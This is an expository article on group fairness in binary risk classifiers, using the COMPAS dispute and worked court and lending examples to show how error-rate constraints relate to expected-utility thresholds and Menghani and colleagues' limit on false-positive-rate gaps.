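# Deriving Group Fairness Constraints on Error Rates from Expected Utility

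## Binary recommendations, error rates and the main fairness criteria

Group fairness constraints on error rates limit how much more often a classifier may be wrong about one group than about another. A classifier here is any procedure that sorts people into two classes, such as lend or refuse, detain or release, and scan or leave alone. Many papers on algorithmic fairness simply state such a constraint as a requirement of fairness. Less often, researchers have tried to derive it from how bad each kind of mistake is, using expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

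For each person, the classifier makes a recommendation, D, which is either 1 or 0. It predicts an outcome, Y, which is also 1 or 0 and is not yet known at the time of the recommendation. A person's risk, p, is the probability that Y = 1 given the available information about them. Statisticians call D = 1 "positive" whether or not it is desirable. It is good news for a loan applicant if Y = 1 means repaying, but bad news for a defendant if Y = 1 means committing another offence.

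### Two groups of 100 people

Suppose a court uses a tool that labels defendants high risk (D = 1) or low risk (D = 0) of reoffending within two years (Y = 1). The high-risk label is bad for the defendant. The available information separates people into only two levels, a 70% risk and a 20% risk, and the tool labels everyone at 70% high risk and everyone at 20% low risk. Group A has 60 people at 70% and 40 at 20%. Group B has 40 people at 70% and 60 at 20%. If outcomes fall exactly as the risks predict, the counts are these:

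| | Group A, Y = 1 | Group A, Y = 0 | Group B, Y = 1 | Group B, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 (high risk) | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 |
| D = 0 (low risk) | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group with Y = 1 | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of people with Y = 0 who receive D = 1 | 18/50 = 36% | 12/60 = 20% |
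| False negative rate (FNR): share of people with Y = 1 who receive D = 0 | 8/50 = 16% | 12/40 = 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR): share of people with Y = 1 who receive D = 1 | 42/50 = 84% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of people with D = 1 who have Y = 1 | 42/60 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% |

The FPR divides the false positives by everyone who does not reoffend. Dividing them by everyone with a high-risk label gives the false discovery rate, which is 1 − PPV and equals 30% in both groups here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly uses the false discovery rate's denominator in its definition of the false positive rate.

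### Five criteria

Each criterion below requires some quantity to be equal across groups. P(X | Z) is the share of people with Z who also have X.

- Statistical parity: equal shares of each group receive D = 1. P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).
- Equal opportunity: among people with Y = 1, equal shares of each group receive D = 1. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B).
- Equalized odds, or error-rate balance: the groups have equal TPR and equal FPR. P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.
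- Predictive parity: among people who receive D = 1, an equal share in each group has Y = 1. P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B).
- Calibration: among people given risk p, a share p have Y = 1, in each group. P(Y = 1 | risk = p, A) = P(Y = 1 | risk = p, B) = p, for every p.

Calibration concerns the risk estimate, and the other four criteria concern the recommendation. A calibrated estimate does not guarantee predictive parity, because the people above the cut-off may have risks well above it in one group and just above it in the other. In the table both hold, since everyone with D = 1 has the same 70% risk. The remaining three criteria fail because the tool labels 60% of group A and 40% of group B high risk, and both the TPR and the FPR differ between the groups.

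Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for statistical parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected that statistical parity allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match, and that it forbids perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. In our example, a perfect tool would label 50 people in group A and 40 in group B, which violates statistical parity but satisfies equalized odds. They had lending in mind for equal opportunity, with Y = 1 for people who deserve the benefit. In the court example, the people with the strongest complaint are those who are labeled even though Y = 0, so the natural counterpart of equal opportunity there is an equal FPR.

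### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over which criterion matters became public in May 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a report on COMPAS. This tool, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for defendants in Broward County, Florida, treating every score above "low" (5 or more) as a high-risk label. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants were labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the main fault in the data inflated the reoffending rate but had little effect on these error rates.

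Replies to ProPublica's analysis used other measures of fairness. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that one group of critics showed COMPAS was well calibrated by race, and that Northpointe showed it satisfied predictive parity. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Northpointe also held that equal error rates are the wrong test for a scale of this kind. ProPublica's own counts partly support Northpointe's reply. Among defendants who scored above low, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The rates differed more among low-scoring defendants, at 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants.

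### Why different base rates force a choice

Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together. Write b for a group's base rate. In a group of n people there are n × b × TPR true positives and n × (1 − b) × FPR false positives. Among people with D = 1, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives

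FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ (unless the tool makes no false positives at all). The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 3/7 × 84% = 36% for group A and 2/3 × 3/7 × 70% = 20% for group B. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so at any cut-off where COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, at least one of its error rates had to differ between the two groups.

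There are three ways to repair part of the table.

1. Keep the PPV at 70% in both groups and bring group A's FPR down to 20%. The formula then gives group A a TPR of about 47%, so its FNR rises from 16% to 53%.
2. Keep the PPV at 70% and give group A the same TPR as group B, 70%. Group A's FPR falls only to 30%, still ten points above group B's.
3. Give group A both of group B's error rates. It then has 35 true positives and 10 false positives, and its PPV becomes 78%, so a high-risk label means something different in each group. (Two levels of risk are too coarse for group A to reach those rates. The arithmetic would bind a better-informed tool as well.)

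Chouldechova calculated that, on the real data, equalizing FPRs while holding the PPV at 59% would raise the FNR for Black defendants to around 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that when she reset the COMPAS cut-offs so that errors fell equally on both groups, the share of correct high-risk labels stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

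A parallel result covers scores, before anyone turns them into yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, took three conditions: calibration within each group, an equal average score across groups for people with Y = 1, and an equal average score across groups for people with Y = 0. They proved that all three hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. A short argument shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. Call the common average scores m1 (for Y = 1) and m0 (for Y = 0). Then each group's base rate satisfies b = b × m1 + (1 − b) × m0, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

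b_A − b_B = (b_A − b_B) × (m1 − m0).

If the base rates differ, m1 − m0 must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with Y = 1 must then have a score of 1 and everyone with Y = 0 a score of 0. The table is calibrated but far from perfect, so it must violate at least one of the other two conditions. It violates both, because people who do not reoffend have an average risk of 0.38 in group A and 0.30 in group B, while people who do reoffend average 0.62 and 0.55. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

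The total amount of unfairness depends on the score's accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) showed in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that for any score calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them equals the score's mean squared error times a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. In the table, this total is 0.185 × 0.101, or about 0.019, and because calibration is perfect, all of it comes from the gaps between average scores. A more accurate score would reduce the total, while an adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only shift unfairness from one form to another.

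Statistical parity also generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. The share of a group with D = 1 is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, so under equalized odds two groups' shares differ by (b_A − b_B) × (TPR − FPR). With unequal base rates, this difference is zero only when TPR equals FPR, which means the recommendation carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion graphically. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that with unequal base rates, no informative but imperfect score satisfies more than one of statistical parity, equalized odds and a form of calibration. They also note that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s.

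None of these theorems ranks the criteria. Kleinberg and his co-authors expressly declined to recommend one. Green and Hu, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, object to calling the result an impossibility of fairness, because the conflict is between statistics. Their objection seems right, but a court or a bank still has to choose a setting for its tool, and every setting will leave a gap in one of these quantities.

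### Utility, and where a limit could come from

An error rate counts mistakes but doesn't measure how serious they are. Chouldechova gives a simple example that takes severity into account, in which a high-risk label brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk label brings the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups is then the FPR gap times the difference between the two penalties. If the maximum is a year in jail and the minimum is no jail, the 16-point gap in the table means that non-reoffenders in group A spend nearly two months longer in jail on average than those in the other group.

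Utility measures such costs and benefits in general, as a number for how good an outcome is or how strongly someone prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act, or EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice under the theory. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared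 with 4. The distances between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. These distances are harder to compare between people. If utility only records each person's own preferences, it does not determine whether a loss of 5 to one person equals a loss of 5 to another.

Based on error rates alone, a rule could permit no gap between groups, whatever their difference in risk, or permit any gap that the difference in risk explains. Both rules have problems. In *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) test the permissive rule on a case where everyone in one group has a 51% risk and everyone in the other has a 49% risk. A tool that labels people high risk from 50% upwards has an FPR of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, and the rule permits this disparity because the risks differ by two percentage points. They suggest that the same disparity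 might be justified if the risks were 99% and 1%. A legislature could choose a limit between these extremes. The alternative is to start from the utilities of right and wrong recommendations and check whether they imply a limit on the gap and, if so, which assumption produces it.

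## The expected utility of a single recommendation

A recommendation about one person can turn out in four ways. The utility matrix lists the utility w_dy of each, where d is the recommendation and y is the outcome. In the court example, w10 is the utility of a high-risk label for someone who would not have reoffended.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | w11 | w10 |
| D = 0 | w01 | w00 |

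The cost of an error is the utility it loses compared with the correct recommendation for the same person:

- false positive: c_FP = w00 − w10
- false negative: c_FN = w11 − w01

Suppose the court detains everyone with a high-risk label and releases everyone else. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) treats every detention as a loss and every prevented crime as a benefit. If a detention is a loss of 1 and preventing a crime is worth 2, then w11 = 2 − 1 = 1 and w10 = −1. Both w01 and w00 are 0, because releasing someone involves no detention and prevents no crime. The error costs c_FP and c_FN are then both 1. If preventing a crime is worth 3, w11 rises to 2, so c_FN rises to 2 while c_FP stays at 1.

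### The gain and the break-even risk

For a person with risk p, the two recommendations have these expected utilities:

EU(D = 1) = p × w11 + (1 − p) × w10

EU(D = 0) = p × w01 + (1 − p) × w00

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gain from recommending 1 rather than 0:

gain = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = −c_FP + p × (c_FP + c_FN).

Menghani and colleagues begin their derivation with this expression. It is a straight line in p. For someone certain not to reoffend the gain is −c_FP, for someone certain to reoffend it is c_FN, and each extra point of risk adds the same amount in between. The line crosses zero at the break-even risk,

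p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Above p* a high-risk label has the higher expected utility, and below it a low-risk label does.

| Risk | Gain with c_FP = 1, c_FN = 1 | Gain with c_FP = 1, c_FN = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 40% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 70% | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Break-even risk | 50% | 33% |

Doubling the disutility of a missed reoffender changes the best recommendation for the person at 40%, but not for the people at 20% and 70%. The tool in the court example therefore gives the best labels under either value.

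The break-even risk can be very low. The expanded version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening as an example, where D = 1 means a blood test. If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the burden of the test on the patient, the test is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 2%, although nearly all the people near that threshold don't have diabetes.

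### What the numbers in the matrix mean

The scale and the zero point of the utilities are arbitrary. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that multiplying every entry by the same positive number only changes the unit, and adding the same number to every entry only moves the baseline. The multiplication cancels in p*, and the addition cancels in the subtractions that define c_FP and c_FN. The best recommendation therefore depends on the four utilities only through the ratio of the error costs. Elkan also requires both costs to be positive. If one is negative and the other is positive, the same recommendation is best for everybody, so no prediction is needed.

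A constant added to both utilities in one column of the matrix, that is, for the same outcome, also cancels. Elkan found an error of this kind in the German credit data, a set of loan records that researchers often use to test classifiers. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay and D = 1 that the bank lends. The published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan objected that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so both refusals must have the same utility. In a consistent account, a repaid loan brings 1, a default loses 5 and a refusal brings 0, which amounts to adding 1 to both utilities for Y = 1.

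Elkan compared a bank that has one customer of each of the four kinds with a bank that makes four loans and gets them all repaid. The first bank loses 4 and the second gains 4, so they differ by 8, but the published costs give a difference of 6. The published matrix and the matrix of actual gains and losses both have c_FP = 5, c_FN = 1 and a break-even probability of 5/6. The published matrix is therefore good enough for deciding about an applicant, but it gives the wrong difference in total utility when two sets of customers contain different numbers of people who would repay. Groups with different base rates differ in this way, so comparing their total utility requires more than the two error costs.

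### Whose utility it is

These utilities are those of the bank, the decision-maker, and the applicant, the decision subject, has different ones. Suppose a loan is worth 3 to applicants who repay it and −2 to those who default, because of fees and damaged credit. Applicants then benefit on average if their chance of repaying is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, while the bank benefits only above 83%. A society that weighted both parties equally and ignored everyone else would add their utilities, making a repaid loan worth 4 and a default −7, for a break-even probability of 7/11, or about 64%. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the bank's best threshold may differ from society's, but each of these three sets of utilities still gives a single threshold.

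In the court example, the error costs can't be derived from the defendant's own utilities. Defendants generally prefer release whether or not they would reoffend, so their own c_FN is negative and a low-risk label is best for them at any risk. A positive c_FN has to reflect the utilities of the people whom detention protects. Menghani and colleagues write of the utility of an individual "receiving" a recommendation, which could mean the person's own utility. But they later call the error costs societal, and only that reading makes sense for a court.

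Diabetes screening is simpler than pretrial detention because an unnecessary test and a missed diagnosis both harm the patient. In pretrial detention, the two kinds of error harm different people. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the harms and benefits of detention fall largely within one community. That may justify adding them up for the community as a whole, but a person jailed without having been a danger is still harmed for the sake of someone else's safety. The utilities below are society's unless stated otherwise.

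### The average loss of a group

In a group of n people with base rate b, the classifier makes n × (1 − b) × FPR false positives and n × b × FNR false negatives. Multiplying each number by its cost and dividing by n gives the group's average loss compared with perfect recommendations:

average loss = (1 − b) × c_FP × FPR + b × c_FN × FNR.

Each error rate counts in proportion to the share of the group that it covers. With costs of 1 and 1, the two groups of defendants have these losses:

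- Group A: 0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 16% = 0.26
- Group B: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 0.24

With error losses of 1 and 2, the groups' average losses are 0.34 and 0.36. Group A's FPR is 16 percentage points higher than group B's throughout, but the average losses are close, and which group's is higher depends on how bad a false negative is. These are losses to society, so they don't show how well the defendants in each group fare.

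### One threshold for everyone

To maximize total utility over many people, add up the gains of everyone who receives D = 1:

total gain = Σ D_i × (−c_FP + p_i × (c_FP + c_FN)).

Each person contributes a term that doesn't depend on what anyone else receives, so the total is largest when D = 1 for everyone whose gain is positive, which means everyone with a risk above p*. A person's group matters only if it helps to estimate their risk. The same threshold applies to the whole population, and the calculation puts no limit on differences between groups.

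*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves this for pretrial detention. It measures utility in violent crimes prevented and counts each detention as a harm equal to c crimes, so the threshold is c. It also shows that if the number of detentions is limited, the court fills the available places with the highest-risk defendants, and the threshold may rise but is still the same for everyone. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the same kind of rule for a decision-maker who pursues only their own utility, and notes that the rule is likely to be unfair by the usual group criteria.

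Adding a fairness constraint can't increase this total, and it usually lowers it. To bring group A's FPR down to 20% while leaving group B alone, the court could hold a lottery and release about 27 of the 60 people at 70% risk. About 8 of them would not reoffend and about 19 would. If each type of error counts as a loss of 1, each release adds 0.4 to the expected loss, and group A's average loss rises from 0.26 to about 0.37. Someone who wants the constraint must therefore value something that the total leaves out.

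### Why a single threshold gives unequal error rates

The groups in the court example have different base rates, but error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. For example, a court might serve two counties, each with 100 defendants and a base rate of 40%, and use a threshold of 50% for everyone.

| | East County | West County |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants labelled high risk | 50, all at 60% risk | 20, all at 60% risk |
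| Defendants labelled low risk | 50, all at 20% risk | 80, all at 35% risk |
| FPR | 20/60 = 33% | 8/60 = 13% |
| FNR | 10/40 = 25% | 28/40 = 70% |

Defendants with the same risk receive the same label in both counties. East County has a higher FPR only because more of its defendants are above the threshold, including more of those who will not reoffend. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made this point with two simulated populations that had the same average risk but different risk distributions. Equal base rates remove the conflict between criteria that Chouldechova and Kleinberg proved, but they do not guarantee equal error rates under a single threshold.

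Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. They met it when they tested whether police officers and lenders discriminate. A double standard shows up at the margin, in the lowest risk at which an officer will search a driver from each group. An FPR depends on everyone above the threshold, however far above it they are, so it can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. With human decision-makers, researchers have to infer the threshold from such statistics. An algorithm's threshold can simply be read off, which removes one reason for using error rates to look for a double standard. (*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* uses the word differently: this 2019 paper defines a classifier's "degree of infra-marginality" by its departure from the decisions that a single threshold on true risk would give.)

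The gaps are large in real data. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated the risk of violent reoffending for 3,377 defendants in Broward County and applied one threshold that would detain 30% of them overall, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues used survey data on about 15,000 American adults and a threshold of 1.5%. The incidence of diabetes was 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among white Americans, but the FPRs were 79% and 67%. They also proved that if the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1 and each group's risks are spread continuously, the utility-maximizing rule violates both statistical parity and equality of FPRs for almost every set of risk distributions. Even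 where the rates are equal, a slight change in one group's distribution would make them unequal.

### The case against error-rate parity

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that error rates are poor measures of fairness and that a classifier should treat people with similar risks similarly. They first argue that a lower FPR need not mean anyone is better off. Suppose the police begin arresting people from group A for minor drug offences, adding 40 defendants with a 10% risk of reoffending. The tool labels all of them low risk, 36 of them do not reoffend, and group A's FPR falls from 18/50 (36%) to 18/86 (21%). The gap with group B almost disappears because the police have arrested more people from group A.

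A high FPR also doesn't show that the predictions for a group are poor. In the Broward County data, the risk estimates separated reoffenders from others about equally well for both races. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the estimates for Black defendants less informative, the FPR fell, but it matched the white rate only once the 76% had dropped to 57%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Similarly, East County has more informative estimates than West County but a higher FPR. West County's poor information does raise its FNR and its average loss, which is 0.36 against East County's 0.30 when each type of error has a cost of 1. Error rates can therefore reveal a badly served group if both are considered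 together with the costs.

Their most practical objection is that parity can harm both groups. Taking 25% as the best threshold for detention, they calculated that equalizing FPRs in Broward County with the smallest loss of utility would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (They print these two figures the other way round, which contradicts their explanation that the threshold would be too strict for white defendants and too lenient for Black communities.) Low-risk white defendants would go to jail, and Black communities would bear most of the additional crime. The objection is very strong for diabetes screening, where departing from the best threshold gives some patients a pointless test and denies others a useful one. It is weaker for detention, because a higher threshold for Black defendants also spares some harmless people from jail, and whether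 the group is worse off depends on how one weighs them against the victims of crime.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) are more cautious. They note that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard and that American courts would probably examine race-specific thresholds very strictly, but they say it is unclear which policy is best in a given case. They suggest reducing the harm without changing the principle, for example by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision. They also list what their utility omits, including long-term effects and differences in how much harm detention does, for example when the person detained is the only carer for their children.

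Infra-marginality is a convincing reason not to treat an error-rate gap as proof of a double standard, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmless. The utility in these papers' basic model is a sum over individuals with no term for how errors are distributed across groups, so it can't produce a limit on the gap.

### What a constraint has to add

The example of groups at 51% and 49% risk, from Menghani and colleagues, shows that a large disparity can bring little utility. With both costs set to 1, labelling someone gains only 0.02 at 51% risk and loses only 0.02 at 49%. At 99% and 1%, the gain and the loss would each be 0.98. Anyone who thinks the disparity is worse in the first case is weighing it against the utility it brings, which requires giving the disparity itself a value.

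A limit on error rates therefore needs a premise beyond the error costs and the rule of maximizing their expected sum. Researchers have tried four:

- **A price on gaps.** Society counts a difference in error rates as a cost in itself, which the gains from the recommendations must outweigh.
- **Equality of group utility.** The average utility of the decision subjects, or of some of them, must be the same in every group.
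- **A welfare function.** Society values the distribution of utility as well as its total, for instance by giving more weight to people who are badly off.
- **Behavior that responds to the classifier.** People decide whether to study, repay or offend partly in view of how the classifier will treat them, so the choice of rule changes the risks that the single-threshold argument takes as fixed.

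## Deriving a linear limit on error-rate gaps

Menghani and colleagues penalize gaps in error rates and derive from this penalty a limit on the FPR gap that grows in proportion to the difference in risk. They call a breach of the limit "insufficiently justified disparate impact". In American law, disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In areas such as employment and housing, it is illegal if no legitimate aim justifies it. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) takes *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) as its model case. The company promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which excluded many more Black than white employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job.

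### The derivation step by step

The derivation covers only people with Y = 0. In the court example, these are the 110 defendants who do not reoffend, 50 in group A and 60 in group B. Let S be the subgroup that may have a complaint, here group A, and let n be the number of its members with Y = 0.

1. The gain from labelling person i high risk is −c_FP + p_i × (c_FP + c_FN), as in the previous section. Average this over everyone with Y = 0 and subtract the average from each person's gain. The −c_FP cancels, which leaves (c_FP + c_FN) × (p_i − p̄), where p̄ is the average risk of people with Y = 0.
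2. Add up these differences over the members of S with Y = 0. The total is (c_FP + c_FN) × n × (p(S) − p̄), where p(S) is their average risk. This is the subgroup's surplus gain.
3. Suppose that S has a higher FPR than the population as a whole. Society then charges S's disparity at c_Δ × n × (FPR(S) − FPR(all)). The part after c_Δ is the number of false positives in S beyond what the overall rate would produce, so c_Δ is a surcharge on each extra false positive.
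4. Require that the charge not exceed the surplus gain, and divide both sides by n × c_Δ:

FPR(S) − FPR(all) ≤ λ × (p(S) − p̄), with λ = (c_FP + c_FN) / c_Δ.

5. Replace the overall averages with those of everyone outside S. If S contains a share s of the people with Y = 0, then FPR(S) − FPR(all) equals (1 − s) × (FPR(S) − FPR(rest)). The same holds for the average risks, so 1 − s cancels and the limit becomes

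FPR(S) − FPR(rest) ≤ λ × (p(S) − p(rest)).

(Menghani and colleagues print the wrong conversion factor in the last step, but they use it on both sides, so the result is correct.)

In group A, 18 of the 50 non-reoffenders are labelled high-risk. The overall FPR of 30/110 would give 13.6, so the group has 4.4 excess false positives. The average risk is 0.38 for the group's non-reoffenders and 0.336 for all 110 non-reoffenders. With c_FP and c_FN both set to 1, the surplus gain is 2 × 50 × 0.044, which is also 4.4. The court's tool is therefore just acceptable at c_Δ = 1 and unacceptable at any higher c_Δ. The final formula gives the same answer: the FPR gap is 16 points and the risk gap is 8 points, so the tool is acceptable only if the allowance λ is at least 2.

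The limit depends on the two error costs only through their sum. A court with costs of 3 and 1 has a break-even risk of 75%, and a court with costs of 1 and 3 has one of 25%, but at the same c_Δ both get the same λ. The break-even risk drops out because the derivation compares each person's gain with the average gain, not with zero. Comparing it with zero would give FPR(S) − FPR(all) ≤ λ × (p(S) − p*). An entire population has no gap with itself, so it would violate this limit whenever its non-reoffenders had an average risk below the break-even point. Subtracting the average is therefore reasonable, but it means the surplus can be positive for a subgroup in which labelling people loses utility on average. Group A's non-reoffenders are such a subgroup, since their average risk of 0.38 is below the break-even risk of 0.5.

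### Why p(S) is not the base rate

Menghani and colleagues describe the right-hand side as a difference in base rates. However, their formula averages risk only over people with Y = 0, who tend to have lower risks than their group as a whole. If b is a group's base rate and v is the variance of risk within it, then for accurate risks

average risk among people with Y = 0 = b − v/(1 − b).

Group A has a base rate of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06, so the average is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. The more widely a group's risks are spread, the further this average lies below the base rate.

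Whether a decision-maker passes the test can depend on whether the limit uses base rates or average risks among people with Y = 0. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes a judge who detains every defendant with a 40% risk of violating the terms of release and frees every defendant with a 10% risk. Group 1 has 30 high-risk defendants out of 100, and group 2 has 40 out of 100. Among those who would not violate the terms, the judge detains 18 of 81 in group 1 and 24 of 78 in group 2, so the FPRs are 22.2% and 30.8%. The base rates are 19% and 22%, but the average risks among people with Y = 0 are 16.7% and 19.2%. At λ = 3, the judge would pass under a limit based on base rates, which would permit a gap of 9 points. The judge fails under Menghani and colleagues' formula, which permits only 7.7 points, less than the actual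 gap of 8.5.

### Subgroups with lower risk

When S has a lower average risk than the rest, the right-hand side is negative, and the inequality would require S's FPR to be lower by at least λ times the difference in average risk. Menghani and colleagues consider this too strict, so for these subgroups they require only that FPR(S) ≤ FPR(rest).

Without this exception the criterion would be absurd. Anyone who checks group A against group B can also check group B against group A. The inequality would then say that A's FPR may exceed B's by at most λ times the risk gap, and also that it must exceed B's by at least that much. At λ = 3, the court would have to give group A an FPR exactly 24 points higher than group B's, and it would have to label more harmless people in group A to get there. With the exception, the criterion confines the gap to a range:

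0 ≤ FPR(higher-risk group) − FPR(lower-risk group) ≤ λ × (difference in average risk).

The exception follows from the decision to charge only for an excess FPR, although it looks like a repair because the algebra doesn't produce it. Its best defence is in the third step, where Menghani and colleagues assume that S has an above-average FPR. If society charges only for an excess, a subgroup at or below the average rate has no excess to justify. A lower-risk subgroup above the average rate has a positive charge and a negative surplus gain, so it always breaches the limit. Charging only for an excess is a value judgement that someone could reasonably reject. For example, a lottery that labels 20% of all defendants high risk passes at every λ, but a person who thinks that low-risk groups deserve fewer errors would object if it gave harmless people in a group with a 1% average risk the same chance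 of that label as those in a group with a 60% average risk.

In the previous section's example, the two counties have the same base rate and the same threshold. East County has more informative risk estimates, so its non-reoffenders have a lower average risk (33%, compared with 38% in West County), but it also has a higher FPR. Under the lower-risk rule, the court therefore breaches the criterion at every λ, even though each defendant gets the best available label.

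### The version for true positive rates

The same five steps work for people with Y = 1. With the average risks now taken over people with Y = 1, the limit is

TPR(S) − TPR(rest) ≤ λ × (p(S) − p(rest)), with λ = (c_FP + c_FN) / c_Δ.

Here c_Δ is the penalty for a TPR gap, which may differ from the penalty for an FPR gap, so each version has its own λ. In the court example, the TPRs are 84% and 70%, and the average risks of reoffenders are 0.62 and 0.55. The 14-point gap requires an allowance λ of at least 2, the same as for the FPR.

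This version limits how much higher a subgroup's TPR may be. That makes sense when a high-risk label is a burden, because reoffenders in group A can complain that the court labels them high-risk more often than reoffenders in group B. With loans, if Y = 1 means repaying and D = 1 means lending, the group with the lower TPR has the complaint. The simplest solution is to reverse the coding, so that Y = 1 means default and D = 1 means refusal, as Menghani and colleagues do with the German credit data. A good applicant whom the bank refuses is then a false positive. Menghani and colleagues also check the two gaps separately, so a group's low FNR can't offset its high FPR, as it can under the equal-cost criterion of Pleiss and colleagues.

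### The groups at 51% and 49%

With a 50% threshold, the groups at 51% and 49% risk have FPRs of 100% and 0%. Since everyone in a group has the same risk, the average risk among people with Y = 0 is also 51% or 49%. At λ = 1, the permitted gap is 2 points and the actual gap is 100 points. For groups at 99% and 1%, the permitted gap is 98 points and the actual gap is still 100, so this tool also exceeds the limit, but narrowly. The first disparity is acceptable only if λ is at least 1/0.02 = 50, and the second only if λ is at least 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Any λ between these values rules out the disparity at 51% and 49% but permits the one at 99% and 1%, which is the result Menghani and colleagues find plausible. With both error costs at 1, this range corresponds to a c_Δ between 0.04 and 1.96.

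| Example | FPR gap | Gap in average risk, Y = 0 | Smallest λ that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups at 51% and 49% | 100 points | 2 points | 50 |
| Groups at 99% and 1% | 100 points | 98 points | 1.02 |
| Court, groups A and B | 16 points | 8 points | 2 |
| Grossman and colleagues' judge | 8.5 points | 2.6 points | 3.3 |

In all four examples there are only two levels of risk, and everyone at the upper level receives D = 1. The smallest acceptable λ is then 1 divided by the distance between the levels. The levels in the court example are 70% and 20%, so the answer is 1/0.5 = 2 whatever the make-up of the groups. If group A had 41 high-risk defendants where group B had 40, the FPR gap would almost vanish, but the tool would still fail at λ = 1.9. The criterion therefore responds to how abruptly the recommendation changes with risk, and a very small gap can breach it. (Menghani and colleagues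 also test for statistical significance when they search for breaches, so in practice they would miss a gap that small.)

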